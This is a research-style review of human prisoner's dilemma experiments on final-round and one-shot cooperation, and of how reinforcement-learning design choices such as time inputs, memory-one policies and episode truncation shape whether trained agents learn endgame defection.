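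Last-round cooperation fell in all four versions, but first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game rose for most of the experiment and then levelled off close to 90%. To see what more practice might do, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's choices and simulated further play. In the easy eight-round game, simulated first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 games, although it was slowly falling. In the other three versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Most of the difference in how fast cooperation fell therefore came from the payoffs rather than from how the people learned.

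In another experiment that Embrey and colleagues describe, Bereby-Meyer and Roth added random variation to the payoffs without changing their average, and people learned more slowly both to cooperate early and to defect late. In another, Kagel and McGee had teams of two choose each move together, and the teams defected earlier than individuals did.

### How many people cooperate in the final round?

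Human cooperation in a known final round is often put at 10 to 20%. The data that Embrey and colleagues collected can be used to check this. Besides Andreoni and Miller's, the earlier experiments are those of Dal Bó; Friedman and Oprea; Bereby-Meyer and Roth; and Cooper and colleagues. The table compares the first game people played with the last. Where an experiment used several sets of payoffs, the table gives the lowest and highest rates.

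| Experiment | People | Rounds per game | First-round cooperation | Last-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 192 | 2 | 18–32% → 13–14% | 10–17% → 5–11% |
| Dal Bó | same people | 4 | 37–44% → 32–34% | 20–25% → 8–12% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 30 | 8 | 43–50% → 63–87% | 23–37% → 3–23% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 74 | 10 | 61% → 93% | 22% → 7% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 14 | 10 | 36% → 86% | 14% → 0% |
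| Cooper and colleagues | 30 | 10 | 60% → 67% | 20% → 27% |

Across the eleven combinations of payoffs and game length in these experiments, last-round cooperation ranged from 10% to 37% in the first game, with a median of 22%. In the last game it ranged from 0% to 27%, with a median of 7%. Only five of the first-game rates and two of the last-game rates were between 10% and 20%. Rates were lower in the new experiment by Embrey and colleagues, averaging 8.0% over the first 15 games and 3.6% over the later games.

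The quoted range is thus too low for many beginners and too high for most people with practice. The 27% in the last game is probably high because Cooper and colleagues' participants played only two ten-round games. The 23% is probably high because it comes from the version of Friedman and Oprea's experiment with the smallest gain from defection. In their other three versions, the rate in the last game fell to 3%.

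### A minority that keeps cooperating

Laboratory sessions are too short to show whether slow unravelling eventually stops. Embrey and colleagues observed more than 200 students for about an hour and a half each. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that brought the same people back online for 20 consecutive weekdays. The researchers recruited 113 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The 94 who finished played an average of 375 ten-round games each and were randomly paired again for each game.

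For the first week, the results resembled those of the shorter experiments. First-round cooperation began above 80%, and cooperation in rounds nine and ten fell from day to day. One player wrote that they tried to cooperate at first, were cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then defected in the last round, then in the ninth, and finally in the eighth. But after about the seventh day, the distribution of first defections stopped changing significantly.

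Mao and colleagues attribute this to players they call resilient cooperators. From day seven onwards, 36 of the 94 players followed grim trigger in at least 80% of their games, cooperating to the end unless their partner defected first. The other 58 began defecting in earlier and earlier rounds before settling down. The resilient cooperators earned less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately refused to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36 resilient cooperators.

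The results of individual games fit this division. If 40% of players are willing to cooperate to the end and pairs form at random, two such players should meet in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of games. In 15 to 20% of games, neither player defected in any round. So at least 15% of final-round choices were cooperative throughout the month, more than in most of the shorter experiments after players had practiced.

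Under the standard payoffs, such a minority might stop the unravelling. Suppose 40% of partners are resilient cooperators who play grim trigger, and the other 60% start defecting in round eight. A self-interested player who starts defecting in round seven earns 5 points and then 1 in each of the three remaining rounds, or 8 in total. A player who waits until round ten earns 14 points over the same four rounds against a resilient cooperator and 5 against anyone else. That averages 8.6, so waiting is better. Without the resilient cooperators, waiting would earn only 5, and defecting first would still be better.

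Mao and colleagues simulated players who learn from their past partners and mostly choose the strategies with the highest expected payoff. When no players were resilient cooperators, defection spread back to the first round within 400 games. When 40% were, cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. About 10% were needed to prevent complete unravelling. But the simulated resilient cooperators never change their strategy, however often others exploit them, and the evidence that real people are this steady covers less than three weeks.

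Embrey and colleagues had reached a less hopeful conclusion, because cooperation unravelled only slightly faster when they removed the most cooperative people from their simulations. Cooperation may have been easier to sustain in the longer experiment because the gain from defection was near the low end of the usual range and players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again, although they were never identified by name. Some players said that cooperation was rational because the experiment was so long. Others mentioned fairness, guilt or the other person's earnings, and some gave no reason beyond the rule they followed.

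### Cooperating for the future or for its own sake

People who defect in the last round may have had different reasons for cooperating earlier. Some may have cooperated only to keep their partner cooperating. Others may be willing to return cooperation even in the last round but defect because they expect their partner to defect. Both groups make the same moves, so we can't tell their reasons apart from the moves alone.

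In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) separated these motives by asking people to choose for several situations at once. In their main treatment, 30 pairs at Tilburg University each played one repeated game in which one player moved first. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.6. The first mover chose an action for the case where the game continued and an action for the case where the round was the last. The second mover made four choices, one for each combination of the first mover's action and whether the game continued. The computer then revealed which situation was real and applied the corresponding choices.

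Second movers could respond to a definite action, so they did not have to guess what their partner would do. A second mover who returns cooperation only when the game continues is therefore cooperating strategically. The table gives each strategy's share of the second movers' choices.

| Second mover's strategy | Share |
|---|---|
| Defects in every case | 44% |
| Returns cooperation only if the game continues | 33% |
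| Returns cooperation in the last round too | 6% |
| Cooperates in every case | 5% |
| Other combinations | 13% |

Strategic cooperation was about three times as common as the two consistently non-strategic kinds combined. The sample was small, though, and 6% of 30 second movers is only about two people. The payoffs also made cooperation hard to sustain. Two self-interested players using grim trigger would have needed a continuation probability of at least 0.61, slightly more than the actual 0.6.

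Across both roles, cooperation was 48% when the game continued and 15% when it ended. Reuben and Suetens attribute slightly more than half of the difference to first movers who expected the second mover to defect, about 40% to second movers who had been cooperating strategically, and almost none to second movers reacting to a defection. The first-mover estimate is less certain than the estimate for strategic second movers because they inferred first movers' expectations instead of observing them. People in two control groups, who learned before choosing whether the round was the last, behaved much the same, so the unusual method probably did not produce the result.

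### Defecting when the end is only a guess

Cooperation can fall late in a game even when nobody knows which round is the last. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played games with a random end against a computer. They knew that the computer used grim trigger, so they had no reason to fear that it would defect first and little reason to care about its payoff. They also knew the continuation probability, which stayed constant within each game and took six values over 24 games.

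As with the standard payoffs, the best plan was to cooperate in every round if the continuation probability was above 0.5 and defect in every round if it was below. It was therefore never best to start by cooperating and defect later. But only 1 to 3% of players followed the best plan in every game, in samples of 100 students, 149 Mechanical Turk workers and another 101 students.

Many players cooperated for a while and then defected until the game ended. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing, since these players seem to be guessing when the last round will come. For example, when the continuation probability was 0.85, which gives an average length of 6.7 rounds, one student defected from round six in two games and from round seven in another. The first guess was correct, but the other two games lasted 15 and 10 rounds. At that probability, a player can expect 500 points from continued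 cooperation with the computer opponent and only 290 from defecting.

In the three samples, between 69 and 78% of players showed this pattern in at least one game. Some of these cases were probably mistakes, because more than half of the players in each sample also returned to cooperation after defecting, which could earn them nothing against grim trigger. But players made fewer mistakes of that kind with practice, while end-timing became more common. It rose from 10% of games in the first half of the experiment to 14% in the second among the first group of students, and from 8 to 12% among the Mechanical Turk workers.

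Replacing a known horizon with a random one does not fully remove endgame behaviour in people. Duffy and colleagues suggest that players commit a form of the gambler's fallacy, believing that a game becomes more likely to stop once it has lasted several rounds.

### The human pattern as a comparison for artificial agents

The closest human comparison for an agent trained over many games is a person who has practiced the game. After practice, 86 to 93% of people cooperated in the first round of the eight- and ten-round games where people learned to cooperate most. In the last round, between 0 and 7% cooperated in most cases, and 23% did where the gain from defection was smallest. First-time players cooperate less in the first round and usually more in the last.

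An average can hide large differences between people. In the month-long experiment, final-round cooperation came mainly from the same 36 players, and most of the others had learned to defect before the end. A single trained policy is therefore more like one person than a group, so researchers need to train several agents separately to find out how much they differ.

They also need to follow those agents during training. If an agent's first defection comes later as training proceeds, the agent may have become more willing to cooperate near the end of the game, or it may only have stopped defecting at random near the beginning. The last round in which it cooperates helps distinguish these explanations, as it did for people.

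## Do people carry habits from repeated games into one-shot meetings?

Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once with an anonymous stranger, although defection would earn them more. They may be following a habit from daily life, where they usually meet the same people again. Experimenters have created habits in under an hour that carried over into one-shot games, but some studies found no such effect, and it probably explains only part of one-shot cooperation.

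### How often people cooperate in one-shot games

The cooperation rate depends on the payoffs and on who is playing. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played one game with one of eight sets of payoffs. Between 47 and 64% cooperated, depending on the payoffs. In another experiment, people played all eight games without learning any results in between. Cooperation ranged from 28 to 49% among 162 students at the University of Nottingham and from 40 to 60% among 160 Mechanical Turk workers.

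One of the eight games had payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20, which are nearly proportional to the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, 38% of the students cooperated, compared with 40% of the online workers who played all eight games and 53% of those who played only one.

The figure of about 37% that some writers quote as the average cooperation rate in one-shot games matches the constant in a regression from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-analysis of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The regression, which Gächter and colleagues reproduce, covers 73 games that people played once or with changing partners. Its constant is the cooperation rate the equation gives when all three payoff measures are zero, not an average. For the standard payoffs, the full equation gives about 31%.

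All these rates are well above the 0 to 7% typical of practiced players in a known final round. Participants in the one-shot experiments had no earlier results to learn from.

### Creating a habit in the laboratory

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether repeated games change how people later treat strangers. They first had 96 people in a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. For 44 of them, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games averaged eight rounds. Players earned 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. For the other 52, the chance of another round was 1/8, so games averaged 1.14 rounds, and defecting against a cooperator earned 6 instead of 5.

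According to the grim-trigger formula, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability is at least 0.25 with the first set of payoffs and 0.4 with the second. The continuation probability was well above the threshold in the long games and well below it in the short ones. People cooperated in about 71% of their choices in the long games and 15% in the short ones. Both groups made about 50 choices, and Peysakhovich and Rand gave the short-game group more starting money so that the groups would finish with similar earnings.

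Everyone then made choices in four one-shot games, none of them a prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, one person splits 100 units of money with someone who has no say. In the public goods game, four people choose how much to put into a common fund, and each unit returns 0.4 to every member of the group, including the contributor. In the trust game, the first player can send 50 units to the second, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 units and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

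The table shows the average share of the available money that people gave. The first player in the trust game could only send everything or nothing, so for that role the table shows the share of people who sent the money.

| Decision | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 10% | 23% |
| Public goods game | 26% | 40% |
| Trust game, second player | 22% | 34% |
| Trust game, first player | 46% | 55% |
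| Ultimatum game, offer | 35% | 38% |
| Average of the five | 28% | 38% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the first player's in the trust game. The dictator game gives the clearest evidence of a change in generosity, because the giver doesn't need to predict any choice by the recipient. Ultimatum offers changed least, and a proposer who fears rejection can make them for entirely selfish reasons.

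The experiment had no group that skipped the repeated games, so the difference could mean that long games made people more generous, that short games made them less generous, or both.

Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the dictator part online with 237 people, whose recipients had not played the earlier games. The continuation probability was 0.8 for everyone, but one group faced partners who played tit-for-tat and the other faced partners who always defected. The first group later gave 27% of the money and the second gave 17%. A long horizon therefore produces the more generous habit only when partners return cooperation.

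### Who shows the carry-over

After the one-shot games in the laboratory, participants answered three short questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 12 days, and participants had to say when it covered half the loaf. The correct answer is 11 days, but many people say six. Psychologists use such questions to estimate how readily a person acts on a first impression. The table gives the average share of money that people gave in the five decisions.

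| Answers | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong (65 people) | 25% | 41% |
| All correct (31 people) | 36% | 33% |

The carry-over came from people who got at least one question wrong. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as support for the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people adopt behaviour that usually pays as a default and become more selfish when they stop to think. The people who answered every question correctly do not fully fit this account, because they gave about a third of the money after either kind of game. Something other than the recent habit must explain their giving. But there were only 31 of them, and in some of the five decisions giving can earn a selfish person money.

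A second laboratory experiment with 122 people tested whether the habit extended to enforcing cooperation. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated another person selfishly. Those who had played the long games spent more to punish the most selfish choices, but the effect was again significant only among people who had gotten at least one of the three problems wrong.

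### Weaker and contrary results

Other researchers have had mixed results, and Peysakhovich and Rand discuss several of them. Bohnet and Huck found that people behaved no differently in a one-shot trust game after repeated play with one partner than after a series of games with strangers. Cooper and Stockman found that earlier experience with different rules had little effect on how people played a public goods game, and that the effect soon disappeared. Bohnet and Baytelman found that repetition increased trust almost entirely by changing what people expected of each other, and may have weakened their willingness to trust for its own sake.

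Two further studies suggest that people lose the habit when it no longer benefits them. Duffy and Ochs, and separately Fréchette and Yuksel, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation was an equilibrium, then changed the game so that it no longer was. Cooperation was somewhat higher in the first decision after the change than in later ones, and it soon settled at a very low level. Participants in *Habits of Virtue* received no feedback between their one-shot games, so they could not unlearn the habit in this way.

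### The cost of mistaking one kind of meeting for the other

A habit of cooperating with strangers could also be the best policy for someone who can't be sure a meeting is one-shot. Suppose an agent meets a partner that plays tit-for-tat. They may never meet again, or they may start a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average. The agent must decide at the start whether to play tit-for-tat itself or always defect.

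| | One-shot meeting | Relationship averaging ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 3 | 30 |
| Agent always defects | 5 | 14 |
| Cost of the wrong choice | 2 | 16 |

If r is the probability that the relationship continues beyond one meeting, cooperation is the better choice when 16r > 2(1 − r), which means r is more than 1/9. An agent that is 85% sure it will never see its partner again should therefore cooperate. For relationships that average L rounds, the threshold is 1/(L − 1), which is 1/4 for five rounds and 1/19 for twenty.

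Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, used simulations to test whether natural selection would produce agents that cooperate in one-shot meetings. In each generation, the program paired 500 agents at random and made each pair's meeting either one-shot or repeated. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher for repeated meetings, and then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's settings with occasional small mutations. Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

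In one set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate beliefs the evidence allowed, and selection acted on how they used those beliefs. The first generation almost never cooperated when they believed a meeting was one-shot. In the main examples, half of all meetings were one-shot, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained 3, and agents that believed a meeting was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. Agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the meetings they believed were one-shot when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96% when repeated games averaged ten.

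With clearer evidence, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, and cooperation in the ten-round case fell to 47%. This agrees with the calculation above. The threshold for these payoffs is about 6%, close to the 7% error rate, so the agents had little to gain or lose whether they cooperated or not.

In the other set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection changed how much evidence they needed before concluding that a meeting would be repeated. With the same payoffs, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot meetings and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones. One-shot cooperation also evolved when agents sometimes defected by accident and used grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat. It failed to evolve mainly where games were so short and the benefits so small that reciprocity itself gave no advantage.

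### Objections to the simulations

The simulated agents had only two options, which may exaggerate the loss from defecting in a repeated game. A real agent could defect at the first meeting and start cooperating if it met the partner again. Against tit-for-tat, with a continuation probability of 0.9, this earns 5 points, then 0, and then 3 in every later round, for an average total of 29.3. Cooperating from the start earns 30, so defecting first loses 0.7 points instead of 16. Since defecting gains 2 points if the meeting is one-shot, the agent should cooperate first only if it thinks a repeated relationship is at least 74% likely.

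McNally and Tanner objected that the simulations left out hesitant strategies of this kind. Delton and colleagues, in *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), accepted that such strategies might weaken the effect but argued that selection would still favour generosity. Whether it would depends on the payoffs. When a cooperating agent gives up 1 point to give its partner 3, the threshold against tit-for-tat is a little over one third, so the agent should still cooperate in some meetings that are probably one-shot, but with the standard payoffs it should not. The argument is stronger if partners are slow to forgive. An agent that opened with defection against grim trigger would again lose 16 points.

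Zefferman (2014) argued that reciprocity under uncertainty does not explain one-shot cooperation and that cultural selection is needed. In a response titled *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) describe the four simulations behind this argument. Two reproduced the original result, but in the other two, which used a different mix of strategies, one-shot cooperation did not evolve.

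Delton and Krasnow reply that in those two simulations the best first move was to defect even when a long relationship was certain. An agent therefore lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting. Their model also predicts defection under those conditions. They add that they had assumed reciprocity already existed and had not tried to explain its origin.

The reply answers the objection that the two sets of results conflict, but it also limits what the original model can explain. Uncertainty extends cooperation to one-shot meetings only in a population where opening with cooperation is already advantageous in long relationships. Zefferman's question of how such a population arises remains open.

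### Concern for others and social norms

People may also cooperate with strangers because they care about them or believe they should. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* describes theories that attribute much of human cooperation to culturally specific norms, which spread through competition between groups. Under these theories, someone who tips a waiter in a country they will never visit again may be following a norm while knowing full well that they won't meet the waiter again.

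Some of the evidence from one-shot games fits this view. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. They also cooperated more when they thought their partner was likely to cooperate, with a correlation of 0.48 among the students and 0.41 among the online workers who played all eight games. A selfish player who knows that the game is one-shot should ignore both factors. Someone who values the joint result or wants to return a kindness would respond to them, but so would someone who treats the game as the start of a relationship.

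Most participants in one-shot experiments say they believe they will not meet their partner again. Delton and colleagues doubt that these reports settle whether participants act on that belief, because the processes that control a choice may differ from those that produce a verbal report. They cite experiments in which people became more generous when they could see a picture of eyes, and less generous when the procedure made their anonymity obvious instead of merely promising it.

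The two explanations are partly compatible, because one concerns why a motive exists and the other concerns what the motive is. A person could care about a stranger because of a history in which cooperation was rewarded. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection for beneficial relationships may have produced people who are generous without expecting any return. Peysakhovich and Rand think that their repeated games changed people's sense of proper behaviour as well as their expectations, though they cannot rule out changed beliefs about what other people are like.

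### What this predicts for an agent shaped by reward

An agent trained by reward is in a similar position to the simulated agents if its training includes both one-shot and repeated meetings. If it can't tell the two apart, it must treat them the same way. Suppose one meeting in ten leads to a relationship averaging twenty rounds with a tit-for-tat partner. Playing tit-for-tat in every meeting then earns more than always defecting, because 1/10 is above the break-even share of 1/19. Training should therefore favour cooperation even though 90% of meetings are one-shot. This cooperation would result from a lack of information, so it would not be evidence that the agent cares about its partner.

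Training should remove cooperation in one-shot meetings if the agent has a reliable signal that no round will follow and has seen that signal often enough in training, because cooperating there only lowers its reward. Delton and colleagues extend their argument to last moves, so the same prediction applies to a final round.

The prediction is less certain for an agent trained only in long games. One-shot meetings never affected its reward, so its behavior in them does not depend on which of the two mistakes is worse. The human experiments suggest that whatever earned reward in training would carry over at first, whether that was cooperation with reciprocating partners or defection against hostile ones. They also suggest that the habit would fade if training continued in one-shot games, and would be weaker in an agent that works out the consequences of each choice before acting. But the people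 in these experiments had a lifetime of other relationships to draw on, while an agent trained from scratch would have only its training games.

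## How does training determine whether an agent can notice the end?

Whether an agent can recognise the last round depends on what it observes or remembers. If games end at a predictable point and the learning algorithm counts no reward after the end, training can teach the agent to defect in that round and no other. Experimenters set all these conditions when they design the training, often for reasons unrelated to endgames.

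### Time-awareness

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied single agents, many of them simulated robots, rather than games between agents. They call an agent time-aware if its input includes the time remaining in the episode. Researchers in optimal control had long known that the best action can depend on the time left, but Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning researchers had largely overlooked this.

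In the simplest example in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning," an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. In a ten-step episode, the agent should stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, much as a player facing tit-for-tat in a ten-round repeated dilemma should cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. A time-aware agent can learn this, but an agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping, because any policy that sometimes jumps will usually jump too early.

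Time-aware agents also learned endgame behaviour that nobody had designed. In one task, a one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward during an episode of 300 steps. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, because the episode would end before the fall could reduce its reward. The agent without the time input did not learn this.

If the time limit never varies, the time elapsed is as useful as the time remaining, and an agent could in principle count the rounds itself. The two inputs have different effects when the length changes. Suppose an agent has learned to defect in the last round of ten-round games and then plays a game of twenty. It should defect in round ten if it sees only the time elapsed, but it has a reason to wait for round twenty if it sees the time remaining.

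### Fixed length with the round shown

An agent that sees how many rounds remain can learn a separate response for the last one. If its partner cooperates in that round with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more points on average than cooperating, as in a one-shot game. This difference is positive for every p, so defection earns more reward even if the partner's behaviour changes during training.

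How fast an agent learns to defect depends on how often it tries defection. A basic policy-gradient method adjusts the policy in the direction that raises expected reward. If a single parameter sets the probability d of defecting in the last round through a logistic function, the gradient towards defection is (1 + p) × d(1 − d). This gradient is about 25 times smaller for an agent that defects 1% of the time than for one that defects half the time. An agent that first learns to cooperate in every round could therefore take a long time to start defecting in the last one, so cooperation there may only mean that training stopped too soon.

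### How the last round affects earlier ones

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. After the last round, it uses the reward alone. In a ten-round game, information about the last round then passes back through the estimates, first to round nine, then to round eight and so on.

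Whether defection also spreads back to earlier rounds depends on the partner. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a partner that follows a fixed rule turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. Against tit-for-tat, only the partner's next move and the number of rounds left matter. The table gives the value of each action when the partner is about to cooperate, assuming the agent plays optimally afterwards.

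| Round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 8 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 7 | 3 + 11 = 14 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Defection is better only in round ten. Cooperation is better by 2 points in round nine and by 1 point in every earlier round, so an agent training against a fixed tit-for-tat partner should learn to cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten. Baker describes the same outcome for learners that face tit-for-tat in games of fixed length.

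The result changes if the partner is learning too, because reward also pushes the partner towards defection in round ten. Suppose the partner cooperates in that round with probability c if the agent cooperated in round nine, and with probability c′ if it defected. The agent itself will defect in round ten, so its expected score in that round is 1 + 4c or 1 + 4c′ points. Cooperating in round nine therefore raises its expected score in round ten by 4(c − c′) points and lowers its expected score in round nine by 1 + p, where p is the chance that the partner cooperates in round nine. While p is close to 1, cooperating gives the agent a higher expected total only if c − c′ is more than about one half.

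As the partner learns to defect in round ten regardless of history, c − c′ falls to zero. Defecting in round nine then gains 1 + p for every p, just as it does in the last round. Once both agents have learned to defect in round nine, the same change can begin in round eight. Training can reproduce backward induction this way without either agent reasoning about the other. The process may also stop partway, because each step can happen only after behaviour in the following round has changed, and agents that rarely defect in the middle of a game are slow to learn what they would earn by doing so.

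### Fixed length without the round shown

Suppose an agent that cannot tell the rounds apart plays N rounds against tit-for-tat. A single defection lowers its total by 1 point, except in the last round, where it raises the total by 2 because the partner can't retaliate.

The agent can't choose the last round, so it can only defect more or less often overall. Suppose it defects with a small probability ε in every round. The change in its total is approximately

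ε × [2 − (N − 1)] = (3 − N)ε.

For small ε, the change in reward over N rounds is about (3 − N)ε, or −7ε in a ten-round game. It is negative when N is above 3, so cooperating earns more reward. The exact change, (3 − N)ε − (N − 1)ε², is also negative at N = 3 for every ε above 0. Such an agent could gain by defecting some of the time only in a two-round game.

To an agent without time information, a ten-round game is much like one that continues with probability 0.9. Defecting at a random point in the ten-round game changes its total by −0.7 points on average. In the indefinite game, it gains 2 points by defecting and has a 90% chance of losing 3, which also averages −0.7. Pardo and colleagues explain that such an agent experiences the time limit as a random chance that the episode will end. If it cooperates throughout, one in ten of its otherwise identical rounds is the last. An algorithm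 that updates one step at a time then settles on a value of 30 points for every round, although only 3 points remain to be earned in round ten.

The agent therefore cooperates in round ten only for lack of information, which lowers its score by 2 points a game. Its cooperation also depends on a partner that retaliates. The same agent should learn to defect in every round against a partner that always cooperates.

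### Policies that see only the previous round

In many experiments, the way policies are represented prevents agents from telling most rounds apart. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its own policy will affect what its partner learns next. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, five probabilities fully describe an agent's policy: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round (both cooperated, only the agent did, only the partner did, or neither did). Game theorists call this a memory-one policy.

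A memory-one policy, which conditions only on the previous round, can represent tit-for-tat, but in a game of three or more rounds it can't represent "cooperate until the last round, then defect". After mutual cooperation, it cooperates with the same probability in round ten as in round two. In Neyman's terms, waiting until round ten to defect against a steady cooperator requires a machine with ten states. A memory-one policy distinguishes only five situations, the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It can't use them to count rounds of mutual cooperation, because each such round leaves it in the same situation.

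Foerster and colleagues also trained these agents on an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor of 0.96, so each round's reward counts for 4% less than the previous round's. This is equivalent to a game that continues after each round with probability 0.96 and lasts 25 rounds on average. The agents had no last round to learn from and no way to recognise one, so their cooperation does not show what they would do at a known end.

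Average cooperation can still fall during a game between memory-one agents. Suppose two agents open with cooperation, each defect 2% of the time after mutual cooperation, and always defect after any other outcome. Their cooperation rate falls from 100% in round one to 71% in round ten, which could be mistaken for an endgame effect if the game ended there. But in a twenty-round game, the rate would follow the same path through round ten and keep falling to 47% by round twenty, so the decline doesn't depend on when the game ends. To distinguish an endgame effect from this drift, researchers can check whether defection after mutual cooperation becomes more common near the end.

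### Networks that can keep count

A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, so it can learn to count rounds even if its input contains only the previous moves. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) used memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round, in its mathematical analysis. In its later experiments, recurrent networks received the same information about the previous round but could remember a sequence of twenty ten-round games.

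These networks could track their position in the sequence by counting all 200 rounds or by counting games, because each game began with a distinctive input. When paired with simpler learners, the networks defected little at first and exploited their partners towards the end of the sequence. This doesn't establish that the networks were counting, since their partners' behaviour also changed over the twenty games.

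A network may not learn to count rounds if counting would barely increase its score. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trains recurrent agents on games of exactly 100 rounds without a round counter, and treats this as an approximation to an endless game because the networks are small. The payoffs support that choice, since steady mutual cooperation earns 100 points and a network would have to count to 100 to gain one more by defecting in the last round. But the agents could have learned to count, and the approximation would be less safe for larger networks or shorter games.

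Pardo and colleagues suggest that memory can partly replace a time input, but they consider it simpler to supply the time directly. Doing so also makes an agent's behaviour easier to interpret, because a failure to count can't explain why an agent cooperates in the last round if its input shows that no rounds remain.

### Random length

Knowing the round number doesn't help an agent predict when a game will end if the chance of stopping is the same after every round. In Baker's training games, that chance was 0.1, and the agents' input included the current round number but not the length of the game. About 39% of games reached a tenth round, and those games had the same 90% chance of continuing as games in their first round.

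Baker then tested the agents in games of exactly ten rounds. The fixed length made the results easier to compare, but nothing in the agents' input marked round ten as the last, and in training, more rounds had usually followed it.

Not every random length has this effect. If experimenters drew the length evenly from 8 to 12 rounds, the chance of another round would be 80% after round eight, 50% after round eleven and zero after round twelve. An agent that could count rounds would then have a reason to defect late in the game. The table shows which designs let an agent learn to defect only at the end.

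| Training games | Agent sees only the previous round | Agent can remember the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, rounds remaining shown | Possible, using the number shown | Possible |
| Fixed length, nothing shown | Not possible in games of three or more rounds | Possible if it learns to count |
| Same chance of stopping after every round | Not possible | Not possible |

### Does the learning algorithm treat the end as an end?

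Training on games of fixed length may not teach an agent about the end if the learning algorithm assumes that the game would have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. Termination means that the task is over and no further reward is possible, while truncation means that the experimenter stopped a task that could have continued.

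One example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, it doesn't matter whether the car is about to crash just after the line. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

The algorithm adds nothing to the last reward after a termination, but after a truncation it adds the estimated value of the situation in which the episode stopped. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping and recommend it when the agent's real task has no time limit. They used it to train the one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

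Whether training treats the end of a game as termination or truncation can reverse what an agent learns in round ten of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent has been cooperating with tit-for-tat, and its value estimates don't depend on the round. With termination, defecting is worth 2 points more than cooperating. With truncation, the algorithm also counts the benefit of starting an eleventh round with a partner about to cooperate rather than one about to retaliate, which is 3 points multiplied by the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is therefore worth 0.97 points more than defecting. The agent can then learn to cooperate in the tenth round of every game, even though no eleventh round ever takes place.

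Experimenters can make this choice without thinking about endgames. For example, Gymnasium's standard tool for limiting an episode to a set number of steps produces a truncation. Meulemans and colleagues made the choice deliberately. When calculating updates for their recurrent agents, they ignored the ends of the individual ten-round games, so moves in one game received credit for rewards in later ones, and the end that mattered for their training was round 200.

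### Why the opening move carries over to one-shot games

A memory-one policy cooperates on its opening move with the same probability whether the game lasts one round or a hundred. If it has learned to open repeated games with cooperation 95% of the time, it will also cooperate in 95% of one-shot games.

A recurrent network that receives no information about the length of the game can't distinguish a one-shot game from the first round of a repeated game, because it has nothing to remember yet and its inputs are identical. Even an agent that has learned to count rounds and defect in round ten must open both games in the same way. Giving it the number of rounds elapsed doesn't help, because that number is zero at the start of every game.

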